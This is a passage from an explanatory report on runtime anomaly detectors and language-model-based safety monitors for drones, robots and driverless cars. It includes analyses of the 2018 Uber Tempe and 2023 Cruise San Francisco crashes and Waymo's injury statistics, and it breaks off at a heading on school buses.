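These cases matter because a planner that misjudges a gap can still send consistent commands to fly through it, just as a classifier can be 99% sure of the wrong category. A monitor that reads only the commands cannot detect this mistake, however well it is trained, because the commands contain no information about the obstacle.

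The share could well be higher for learned controllers, though nobody has tested this with Superialist. Training often penalises jerky commands, as it did for the fast drone with the safety filter, so a network may learn to give smooth commands even where they are wrong.

Statistical models trained on normal flights can also miss faults in flight logs. Tan, Minn and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones*, simulated a broken barometer whose status reading stayed at 0 for a whole mission. Five such models, deciding by majority vote, flagged only 2.5% of the log entries, because the wrong value was constant and caused no sudden change. A simple rule that the reading must be 1 flagged all of them. When a motor was weakened to 70% of its capacity, the rules flagged 28% of entries and the models 64%.

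Khatiri and colleagues suggest combining their monitor with data from the camera and from inside the planner. This would probably catch more of the steady failures, but the monitor would then have to be rebuilt for each planner.

### What earlier detectors learned as normal

Superialist learned what steady steering looks like. Other detectors learned something else as normal, and so they catch different failures.

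Sindhwani, Sidahmed and Jones (2020), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Self-flying Delivery Drones*, modelled the physics of flight. Wing Aviation's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for autonomous vehicles*, a patent by a drone delivery company, gives the details. The model predicts how the drone's motion should change:

ẋ = f(x, u),

where x is the drone's state, u the control commands and ẋ the rate at which the state changes. The anomaly score is the average of |ẋ − f(x, u)|² over a flight, so it rises when the aircraft doesn't respond to its commands as it should. A drone with a failed motor would score high.

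Thousands of flight logs contain some undiscovered faults, which the model would learn to treat as normal. Training therefore alternates between fitting f to the flights and reducing the weight of those that fit worst, until the worst have almost no influence. In the reported setting, training keeps about three quarters of the flights.

This detector had the most realistic test of the four in this group. Wing ran it on 5,000 real outdoor missions, about 12% of which had anomalies, including deliberately disabled actuators and winds above 10 metres per second. A randomly chosen abnormal flight scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 90% of the time. However, the anomalies include flights whose basic statistics, such as tilt, were far from average, and these are presumably easy to spot. The score would also stay low for a healthy drone flying smoothly into a tree, because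 its motion follows the expected physics until impact.

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana et al., 2019) used autoencoders on a car's camera images. Its monitor, SelfOracle, learned what three simulated tracks look like in good weather. To set the alarm threshold, the team chose an acceptable false-alarm rate and fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the reconstruction errors from normal driving. In their example, the errors average 0.038, and the threshold is 0.056 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.065 for 1%.

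Three driving networks then steered through darkness, rain, snow and fog, with crashes and departures from the road counted as failures. At the 5% setting, the best-known version of the monitor warned of 405 of 526 failures (77%), but it also raised 1,027 false alarms, so only 28% of its alarms were correct. The paper's introduction reports the 77% alongside a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions, but the results table gives 4.6% at that setting. At the stricter setting, the monitor caught only 56% of the failures. The weather was artificial, but the failures were the driving networks' own mistakes.

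The paper reports warnings up to six seconds ahead, though the team cautions that the bad weather built up gradually throughout the tests, which may have made early warning easier. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) makes the more basic criticism that SelfOracle's only connection to the driving network is the shared training data. It can detect that the road looks unusual but not whether the car is coping, whereas Superialist monitors how the drone is coping and cannot detect unusual surroundings.

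In *DronLomaly*, Shar, Minn and colleagues trained an LSTM, a network with a memory for sequences, on normal flight logs from a baseline drone. The network learns how the readings usually follow one another, and the monitor raises an alarm when the actual readings differ too much from the predicted ones. They report 97% recall and 96% precision on logs from three autopilots, where the faults were artificial values they had inserted.

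The same network did much worse when Tan and colleagues, three of whom had worked on DronLomaly, retested it on varied simulated missions. The alarm threshold is the number of standard deviations by which a reading may differ from its prediction.

| Detector | Normal entries flagged | Entries flagged during a crash | Entries flagged with a weak motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DronLomaly's network, 2 standard deviations | 38% | 95% | 37% |
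| DronLomaly's network, 3 standard deviations | 13% | 5% | 16% |
| Tan and colleagues' rules and models combined | 3% | 99% | 68% |

The network was not useful at any threshold in the retest. Tan and colleagues think it had overfitted to one mission and so flagged a different route as a fault. Their own detector works better, partly because it has separate rules for take-off, cruise, return and landing. But it was also tested in simulation, on logs of fewer than 700 entries each.

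### Learning what danger looks like

Superialist and its forerunners learned mainly from normal behaviour. Ayotunde, Xu and colleagues (*Uncertainty-Guided Label Rebalancing for CPS Safety Monitoring*, 2026) instead trained a network on labelled examples of unsafe flight from Khatiri and colleagues' drone data. Safe windows outnumbered unsafe ones 76 to 1, which makes the unsafe ones hard to learn.

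Their solution is to relabel some safe windows as unsafe on purpose, choosing those with the most erratic motion. If z is the number of standard deviations by which a window's uncertainty score exceeds the average for safe windows, the probability of relabelling it is

max(tanh(z − τ), 0),

where τ sets how unusual a window must be before it can change. With τ = 1, a window at z = 1.5 has a 46% chance of being relabelled, and one at z = 3 has a 96% chance.

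The network reached an F1 score of 0.80, against 0.66 for the best alternative. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, where 1 is perfect. Superialist's F1 for danger was also 0.80 on the older flights and 0.47 on the new ones, but those scores are for whole flights rather than five-second windows, so they can't be compared with the network's. The new network also receives the drone's position, the input that had made Khatiri and colleagues' autoencoder overfit, so it may have partly learned where the boxes tend to stand.

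Ayotunde and colleagues also used recordings of a real four-legged robot that a person steered through a forest, where plants caught its legs and logs tripped it. The F1 score on these recordings was 0.52, so real entrapments were much harder to recognise than simulated near-collisions.

Telling the monitor what to look for can also help. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) describes a search for logic flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot. An agent read 25 flawed and 25 harmless logs. When it was told which flaw to look for, it found 19 of the flawed logs and raised 3 false alarms. Without that hint, it found 18 and raised 11 false alarms.

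Tests on physical faults are becoming more common, but they are small. *AeroTSBoost* (2026) describes a detector trained on labelled logs from real PX4 drones and tested on flights with real faults from a separate collection. *Unsupervised Maneuver-Aware Acoustic Fault Detection for Autonomous Drones* (2026) notes that autoencoders have become a dominant way to detect faults, including damaged propellers, by sound. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) compares several detectors, two of them autoencoders, on 18 real flights of a six-rotor drone. Six flights had undamaged propellers, six had a blade with 5% chipped off, and six had a blade with 10% chipped off. With only six healthy flights, even a detector that raised no false alarms could have a long-run false-alarm rate of up to 39% per flight.

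## A drone that consults a language model about strange scenes

Superialist reads only the drone's commands, so it cannot detect a danger that leaves the steering steady. Other monitors interpret the scene around the robot using language models, which are networks trained on large amounts of text, or vision-language models, which also accept images.

### Traffic lights on a truck

A Tesla's display once showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car because a truck was carrying real traffic lights that were switched off. Other Teslas have braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) call these semantic anomalies, scenes in which every object is familiar but the combination misleads the robot.

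Image-based OOD scores measure how unusual a scene looks, and a truck and a traffic light both look ordinary. Uncertainty estimates flag doubtful detections, but the objects on the truck really are traffic lights, so the detector can be right and confident. The error comes later, when the planner treats them as signals for the car.

Elhafsi and colleagues staged 49 such drives in the CARLA simulator, with lights on trucks, stop signs on billboards, and odd objects such as an elephant in the next lane. In all of them the car stopped somewhere unsafe, such as the middle of a junction. Twice a second, the monitor's object detector listed in words what the camera showed. A language model (OpenAI's text-davinci-003) checked whether each object was common on roads and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre, then classified the scene as normal or anomalous.

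The team compared this with two conventional monitors. One, SCOD, estimates the object detector's epistemic uncertainty, and the other uses the Mahalanobis distance. The right half of the table shows results from a separate test on ordinary drives, in which the monitors had to catch the object detector's mistakes.

| Monitor | Semantic anomalies caught | Normal scenes flagged | Detector mistakes caught | Correct detections flagged |
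|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% | 9% | 42% |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% | 80% | 46% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 21% | 39% | 55% |

The 92% detection rate comes from a lenient test, because one alarm at any moment while the anomaly was in view counted as a detection. An anomaly visible for five seconds gave the monitor ten chances. But when the team replaced the object detector's output with correct descriptions, the language model caught all 50 anomalies and flagged only 8% of normal scenes, which would be hard to achieve by luck. Most of its original errors therefore came from wrong descriptions. In one case, the object detector had described a real stop sign as "an image of a stop sign on a billboard".

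The language model flagged correct detections more often than wrong ones, so it was useless for catching the detector's mistakes. SCOD was much better at catching them, though it also flagged nearly half of the correct detections. A robot would need both kinds of monitor.

The method did worse at predicting when a learned controller would fail. Elhafsi and colleagues also tested it on a controller for a robot arm that puts blocks into bowls, with an extra object on the table that resembled a block or a bowl. The language model flagged 86% of these lookalikes, much as a person would. It flagged 83% of the attempts that failed and 90% of those that succeeded, so its alarms did not predict failure. The controller also failed on about 30% of attempts with no extra object on the table, often for no visible reason.

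### From a scene to an alarm

A drone cannot wait for a large language model to examine every image. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, therefore split the work between a fast check and a slow one. They call the system AESOP, after the author of the fable about the tortoise and the hare. The fast check has five steps:

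1. An object detector lists what the camera shows and where, for example a drone "on the red box".
2. The software inserts the list and the drone's current task into a standard text.
3. A small language model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions.
4. The software compares the new embedding e with stored embeddings from normal flights. The similarity to a stored embedding s is the cosine of the angle between them, (e·s)/(|e||s|), which is 1 when they point the same way. The anomaly score is minus the highest similarity.
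5. If the score exceeds a threshold, the alarm sounds.

Suppose the drone has stored two embeddings, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), though real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. A new scene with the embedding (0.6, 0.8) has similarities of 0.6 and 0.96, so its score is −0.96. A scene with the embedding (−0.6, 0.8) has similarities of −0.6 and 0, so its score is 0. With a threshold of −0.9, only the second scene sets off the alarm.

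The software scores each stored experience against all the others and sets the threshold at the value that 95% of the scores fall below. About one normal moment in twenty will then cause an alarm. At ten checks a second, that averages one every two seconds, although the alarms would probably come in clusters. For the real drone, the team instead chose a threshold that caught at least 90% of the anomalies in a set of trial scenes. This method requires examples of anomalies, which are rare by definition.

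Sinha and colleagues compared this check with asking GPT-4 about every scene. One test used written descriptions of what an air taxi might encounter, and another used the simulated drives with misleading signs and lights. Balanced accuracy averages the share of anomalies caught and the share of normal scenes passed.

| Method | Accuracy, air taxi | Balanced accuracy, driving | Time per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
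| MPNet embedding (110 million parameters) | 93% | 82% | 0.03 s |
| Mistral embedding (7 billion parameters) | 94% | 95% | 0.32 s |
| GPT-4, immediate answer | 75% | 78% | – |
| GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | 86% | – | 18.9 s |

The embedding times were measured on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer small enough for a drone, and exclude the 0.025 seconds the object detector takes. GPT-4 ran remotely. At 5 metres per second, a drone flies about 27 centimetres during the whole fast check with MPNet and 94 metres during GPT-4's reasoning.

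The comparison somewhat favours the embedding check. An anomaly here means something that differs from the robot's normal experience, and only the embedding check could use that experience. In the air-taxi test, the stored scenes also covered almost every normal object, and accuracy fell when they covered fewer.

The fast model, MPNet, flew on the real drone but missed 31% of the driving anomalies. Mistral had the best driving result, missing 5%, but only with corrected scene descriptions. With the object detector's raw output, its accuracy was about 70%. When the stored scenes left out the routes on which anomalies appeared, the false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 19% for Mistral and from 5% to 57% for CLIP, which turns the image itself into an embedding. CLIP's rate rose more because unfamiliar streets look different from the stored scenes even when nothing on them is strange.

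### Keeping the fallback routes open

After an alarm, the software sends a larger language model the scene description and a list of fallbacks. The model outputs either "continue" or the number of a fallback. This step applies a view that Sinha had argued for earlier with other colleagues, that unfamiliar inputs should be judged by their effect on the whole system.

A drone can lose a fallback option while it waits for the language model's answer. Suppose it flies at 2.5 metres per second, one fallback is to hover in a clear area that ends 5 metres ahead, and the answer takes 1.5 seconds. If the drone keeps its speed, it covers 3.75 metres while it waits. Braking at 2 metres per second squared then takes another 1.56 metres, so it overshoots the area. If it instead slows at 0.5 metres per second squared from the moment of the alarm, it covers 3.19 metres while it waits and needs 0.77 metres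 to stop at the same braking rate, which leaves about a metre to spare.

AESOP's planner makes such adjustments automatically. It repeatedly computes one main plan towards the goal and one fallback plan for each fallback region, such as an empty field. T is the length of the plans and K is the longest expected delay of the language model. The planner minimises the cost of the main plan, for example its distance from the landing pad, under four rules:

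- Every plan obeys the drone's equations of motion, its limits and the known obstacles.
- Fallback plan i ends inside region i by time T.
- All plans begin with the same command.
- The fallback plans share all their commands until time K, so uᵢ(t) = uⱼ(t) for any two fallbacks i and j and every t up to K.

Because of the last rule, the drone can start flying the part shared by all the fallback routes as soon as the alarm is raised, before the language model has chosen one. During normal flight only the first command has to match, so the fallbacks restrict the drone very little.

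Sinha and colleagues prove that if the planner finds a solution at the start, the drone always stays within its limits and can always reach at least one fallback region. If the language model chooses a fallback, the drone arrives there within T + 1 time steps of the alarm. The proof assumes that the motion model is exact, that the language model answers within K time steps, and that the drone can stay in each region indefinitely, as it can once it has landed. It does not cover whether the language model chose the right fallback.

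The answer can also be out of date, because it describes the scene at the moment of the alarm. Somebody could walk onto the landing site while the model is still computing. For driving, *Steins;Gate Drive* (Qiu and Schotten, 2026) attaches to each slow decision the conditions under which it is valid, the conditions for abandoning it and a fallback action.

### A landing pad with another drone on it

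The team simulated 500 flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment. AESOP reached the fallback region chosen by the language model in every flight. A planner that kept fallback routes open but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that looked for a route only after the answer arrived succeeded in 15%. These results are strong evidence for planning around the delay, but they provide little evidence about detection, because the simulation supplied the observations as text and assumed that every answer arrived within 1.5 seconds.

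In the hardware tests, a quadrotor had to land on a red box among clutter such as a football and a drill. It could fall back to a blue box or hover in a holding zone. GPT-3.5 was the slow model and took 3.1 seconds on average. The team set K to 4.3 seconds, the time within which 95% of 500 trial queries returned. The drone flew at less than 1 metre per second, so it would travel less than 4.3 metres in that time.

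When another drone was on the red box, the quadrotor backed away and landed on the blue one. When both boxes were occupied, it flew to the holding zone. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the alarm, but GPT-3.5 classified it as harmless, and the drone slowed, then continued and landed. Sinha and colleagues do not report how often they repeated each scenario. A motion-capture system measured the drone's position, as in several of the other laboratory tests.

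With the 95% setting, about one answer in twenty could also arrive after K, when the guarantee no longer holds. None did in these flights, and Sinha and colleagues leave open what the drone should do if an answer is late. Choosing a default fallback would be a simple solution.

Wrong answers are the larger problem. In the air-taxi test, GPT-3.5 with step-by-step reasoning intervened in 82% of the dangerous anomalies and 28% of the harmless ones. If the fast check catches 90% of dangerous scenes and the slow model intervenes in 82% of those, the system misses about a quarter of the dangerous scenes. GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning did better, with rates of 89% and 10%. But if 50 of 1,000 anomalies were dangerous, GPT-4 would intervene correctly about 45 times and needlessly 95 times. Newer models probably make fewer such errors, but longer reasoning takes more time.

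### Reasoning before the emergency

Running the slow models before anything goes wrong removes much of the delay. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called FORTRESS that does this. During normal flight, a vision-language model picks possible landing spots from the camera image, such as empty flat roofs. A reasoning model lists about ten general dangers, such as "near human" or "high temperature". The software then uses conformal prediction on descriptions of safe scenes to set a similarity threshold for each danger.

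After an alarm, the drone compares the descriptions of nearby objects with the listed dangers and plans a route to a landing spot that avoids any object that matches. On the drone's computer, the comparison took 0.011 seconds and the planning 1.28. The queries made in advance took between 4 and 16 seconds each. At 5 metres per second, the drone would fly about 6.5 metres before it had a new route, which is far less than if it waited for GPT-4 but still too far to avoid a tree that appears 3 metres ahead.

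Ganai and colleagues also tested the danger check on recordings from ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in a room under construction. The check had to tell a ladder from a ladder with a person on it, for example. Its balanced accuracy was 90% with the Qwen2 embedding model, compared with 87% for querying OpenAI's o3-mini directly and 85% for o4-mini. With two other embedding models, it was 73% and 66%. Qwen2 had been the worst of the three in the team's written tests on boats and cars, so an engineer relying on those tests would have chosen the wrong model. The system gives each danger a fixed radius and treats it as stationary.

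In *Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026), the robot instead stores a library of things that have caused trouble before. Its fast check compares camera images with this library, and after each new disturbance a vision-language model works out the cause. The robot can therefore recognise a danger only after surviving a first encounter with it.

### Vision-language models on drones and ground robots

Newer models still have this delay. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that the time spent diagnosing a failure may cause the collision that the diagnosis was meant to prevent. One remedy is to have conventional software fly the drone and use the model only for advice.

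Sodre, Barcelona and colleagues (*Vision-Language Models as copilots for Autonomous UAV Navigation*, 2026) tested a vision-language model as an adviser to a simulated PX4 drone that followed painted lines and QR codes. The conventional controller ran at 30 to 50 cycles a second. The drone slowed down while it waited for the model's advice and recorded where it had taken each picture, so that it could go back if it had flown past a turning. In half of the tests, the team made 50% of the QR codes unreadable.

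| Advising model | Average delay | Missions completed, intact codes | Missions completed, damaged codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 0% |
| Moondream (1.8 billion parameters) | 0.7 s | 0% | 17% |
| LLaVA-Llama3 (8 billion) | 2.7 s | 80% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (11 billion) | 5.6 s | 100% | 79% |

The slowest model was the most useful. Some of these percentages may rest on as few as five flights, but the gaps are large. With intact codes, no model improved on conventional software, and two made performance worse. With damaged codes and the fastest model, the drone strayed as far as 28 metres from its route. Only 1.4% of Moondream's answers were in the required format, and the software discarded the rest.

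In *OnFly*, Zheng, Ban and colleagues (2026) ran a vision-language model entirely on board a real drone that followed spoken-style instructions. The system chooses the next target frequently, checks progress in a separate, slower process, and uses a geometric check to correct unsafe targets. In simulation, it completed 67.8% of tasks, compared with 26.4% for the best earlier method. Task completion is only indirect evidence about safety.

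Vision-language models do much worse as direct judges of danger. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, November 2026) tested how well three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters could label 34,912 camera frames from three ground robots as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The true labels came mostly from the distance to the nearest person or obstacle. "Unsafe" meant contact or a gap below a threshold of 35 to 60 centimetres, depending on the robot.

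No model in any of the 96 settings recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames. The best overall accuracy was 73.4%, but labelling every frame "safe" would have scored 71.6%. Adding laser and motion readings to the input did not help consistently.

Farooq and colleagues then counted "potentially unsafe" as a warning. In its best settings, the model InternVL gave a warning before 84 of 86 unsafe events. But it labelled only 54% to 57% of all frames correctly in those settings, and a model that warns often enough will warn before almost any event. Timing was also poor. In the setting with the highest number of useful warnings, 19 came early enough for the robot to stop and no more than five seconds earlier than necessary, 49 came too early, 11 came too late, and seven events had no warning.

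The test was hard because the models had no training for this task and the instructions left out the distance limits. Larger models might do better. But a laser scanner measures these distances directly, and a stopping rule needs only those measurements. The case for language models is stronger for dangers that distance does not reveal, such as a burning roof or a drone already parked on the landing pad.

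### One opaque model guarding another

*PEACE* (2026) points out that controllers that turn images and instructions directly into movements are opaque and hard to audit against explicit safety rules. A language model is just as opaque, so a guard that relies on one may be just as hard to audit. Elhafsi and colleagues found that reordering the list of objects in two scenes reversed the model's verdict, although the scenes had not changed. Confidence scores may not expose such errors. In some of Farooq and colleagues' settings, InternVL was more confident when wrong than when right.

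One reply is that the language model has little power. In AESOP, it only picks from a short list of routes that a conventional planner has already checked, so a bizarre answer cannot produce a bizarre manoeuvre. This does not prevent the most serious error, because the list also includes "continue", and choosing it wrongly sends the drone back towards the danger.

Another reply is that a guard can be useful without being transparent if it fails on different occasions from the system it guards. The comparison with SCOD supports this, since the language model caught scenes that the detector's own uncertainty missed. But AESOP's fast and slow checks read the same description from the same object detector, so if the detector overlooks a cable across the landing pad, neither check can notice it. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) makes a similar criticism of systems that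 pass a vision program's output to a separate language model, and proposes a single vision-language model that runs beside a driverless car's controls. This removes the errors that arise between the two programs, but leaves no written description for an engineer to check.

Designers can also make parts of the guard easier to inspect. FORTRESS can log which of the dangers on its list ruled out each fallback. If "near human" ruled out a roof, for example, an engineer can check whether anyone was there. The log covers only the dangers on that list, which a reasoning model wrote.

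*Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) estimates the robot's progress on a task from the controller's internal values with a simple linear formula, so it doesn't need a second large model. It warns when progress departs from what is expected. It needs only successful runs for training and works 5 to 20,000 times faster than an external monitor based on a large model. But it depends on how the controller represents the scene, so, like the runway monitor that used the detector's internal values, it may fail when the network it monitors fails.

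## Driverless cars: two crashes and the injury record

Most of the tests described so far took place in simulators and laboratories. Driverless cars already drive on public streets, and they log what their software computes, so investigators can compare what a car detected with what it did. Investigators have done this in detail for a 2018 crash in Arizona and a 2023 crash in San Francisco.

### Tempe, 2018: six seconds of changing labels

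On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had built the car from a Volvo SUV, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The timeline below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

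| Seconds before impact | Speed | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
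| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It could not calculate movement from a single position, so it usually predicted that the new object would stay where it was. When a label lasted a few tenths of a second, the software had several positions again, but it also assumed a typical goal for that kind of object, which for a vehicle or a bicycle was to follow its lane. The software therefore never predicted that she would walk into the car's path.

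Uber's software had no built-in assumption that people might cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only by tracking someone continuously as a pedestrian, so a brief "pedestrian" label would not have helped. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block.

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber defined an emergency as one that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. The software then held back the brakes for one second, a delay that Uber called action suppression. Uber had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. It gave the software time to check the danger and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay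 began.

After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It no longer could, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. When the emergency began, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and needed about 40 metres to stop within Uber's braking limits. Braking at once within those limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. With the faster build-up of braking that Uber allowed after the crash, it would have been about 23 mph. But 2.6 seconds before the impact, the car was still about 50 metres away and could have stopped in 42, so the wrong predictions did more harm than the delay.

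For about a second, the software's label also switched back and forth between a vehicle and an unknown object, which was a sign that something was wrong. Kahn and colleagues' ground robot slowed down when its networks disagreed, but Uber's software had no rule for slowing down when a label was unstable. The car stayed between 44 and 45 mph until it began to slow for a planned right turn. Ordinary braking of 2 m/s² from the moment the label began to alternate would have cut the impact speed to about 23 mph. It would also have delayed the car's arrival at the crossing point by about a second, which might have given the woman enough time to get clear. Braking whenever a label is unstable would also slow the car for many harmless objects, but gentle braking is a much less serious false alarm than an emergency stop.

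Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but it was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a track test by a British research company also found that the standard car avoided a dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

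Uber's design relied on the operator as the last protection, which required constant attention from someone who had almost nothing to do. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. An attentive driver could have stopped in time. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing one. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars a few months earlier and rarely checked the recordings that showed where operators were looking.

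Uber then changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, and to brake even when braking can only soften a collision. It dropped the one-second delay and left Volvo's system switched on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The simulation is weak evidence about other crashes, because the engineers already knew which case the software had to handle.

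### San Francisco, 2023: a fallback that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi dragged a woman about 20 feet (6 metres) along a street in San Francisco. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. The woman had crossed against the signal and stopped in the lane next to the taxi's. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her in front of the taxi, and the Nissan's driver fled.

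Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which came with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The legal scholar Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients include Cruise and General Motors. The safety engineer Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two documents into one timeline. He advises readers to assume that both show Cruise in the best possible light, which makes the faults they report more credible. Times are measured from the moment the taxi hit the woman.

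- **7.7 seconds before:** The software predicts that the woman will cross the taxi's lane. The taxi speeds up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she is in that lane.
- **4.8 seconds before:** The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but the software does not consider that the two might collide.
- **2.9 seconds before:** The Nissan hits her. The taxi is travelling at 17.6 mph, slightly behind the Nissan.
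- **2.0 seconds before:** The software loses track of her, and afterwards detects her only now and then.
- **0.78 seconds before:** She enters the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead. Immediate braking would have avoided her, but the taxi speeds up slightly.
- **0.25 seconds before:** The software orders braking and steering.
- **Impact:** The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph. The software records a collision from the side.
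- **1.78 seconds after:** The taxi stops with the woman underneath it.
- **1.83 seconds after:** The taxi starts moving again to pull over, and reaches 7.7 mph.
- **8.8 seconds after:** The taxi stops for good.

Pulling over was a fallback response. After a collision, the software chose between staying where it was and leaving the traffic lane, based on where the impact was, who else was involved and how severe it seemed. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) attributes the pullover to the software wrongly concluding that the impact was from the side. The woman was too close to the taxi for its laser scanners to see her well. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them.

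The taxi stopped when it did by luck, because one wheel was spinning against the woman's legs and the software classified this as a fault in the car's movement. Otherwise, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

As in Tempe, the software did not act on information that called for caution. It had braked for something in the road that it assumed might be a person. The taxi drove on a twentieth of a second after stopping, although the software had not located the person. Remote staff had a video connection within five seconds of the impact, so a short wait would have let someone see what had happened. Koopman suggests that Cruise's design may reflect earlier criticism of stalled robotaxis that blocked traffic. Stopping in a lane and leaving it are both hazardous, and choosing between them depends on perception, which is least reliable just after a collision.

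Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Koopman objects that the software was tracking a person stranded between lanes of traffic as another car approached her. Nobody could have predicted exactly where she would land, but the taxi didn't need that prediction to slow down beside her, and slowing down would have made every later mistake less harmful.

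Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven a little over 5 million miles, according to Luu's notes on the law firm's report. The probability of at least one such collision in 5 million miles is 39% at the higher rate and 5% at the lower one, so the crash favours the higher end of Cruise's range.

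More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but Cruise left it out of its first report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

### Waymo's injury figures

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now has the largest published safety record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

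| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's cars were involved in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, 93% fewer than the expected 93. The weakest result was for rear-end crashes, with 88 causing injuries against an expected 169. These 88 made up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

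Waymo's researchers count the company's crashes using the reports that NHTSA requires, and calculate human drivers' crash rates from police records and estimates of miles driven. They weight the human rates towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo's staff developed the method, but peer-reviewed journals have published it, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculation.

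Critics can question the comparison in several ways:

- **Reporting.** Companies must report almost every contact, but many human drivers never call the police. The researchers correct for this in the "any injury" row, using a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about three quarters. They do not correct the other two rows, which probably makes Waymo's advantage there look smaller than it is.
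- **Choice of drivers.** The human rate includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. Beating it does not show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person in a new car. In a study of insurance claims that Waymo conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re, its injury claims were 92% below those of all drivers and 90% below those of drivers in recent models. The age of the cars therefore explains little, but nobody has a good count of the miles that sober and attentive people drive.
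- **Roads and conditions.** The figures exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles to compare, and none of the cities gets much snow. The researchers could not adjust for the time of day. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point to Waymo's restriction to urban roads it has already mapped.
- **Small numbers.** The 95% reduction in serious crashes rests on about three Waymo crashes, against 58 expected. Chance alone could make the true reduction anything from about 85% to 99%. The researchers mark a crash as "unknown" until they get the police report, so the count could rise.

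None of these objections seems large enough to reverse the result. On city streets like these, Waymo's cars injure people much less often than human drivers do. But a low average injury rate doesn't rule out a repeated mistake that rarely causes a crash.

### Stopped school buses and a child in Santa Monica

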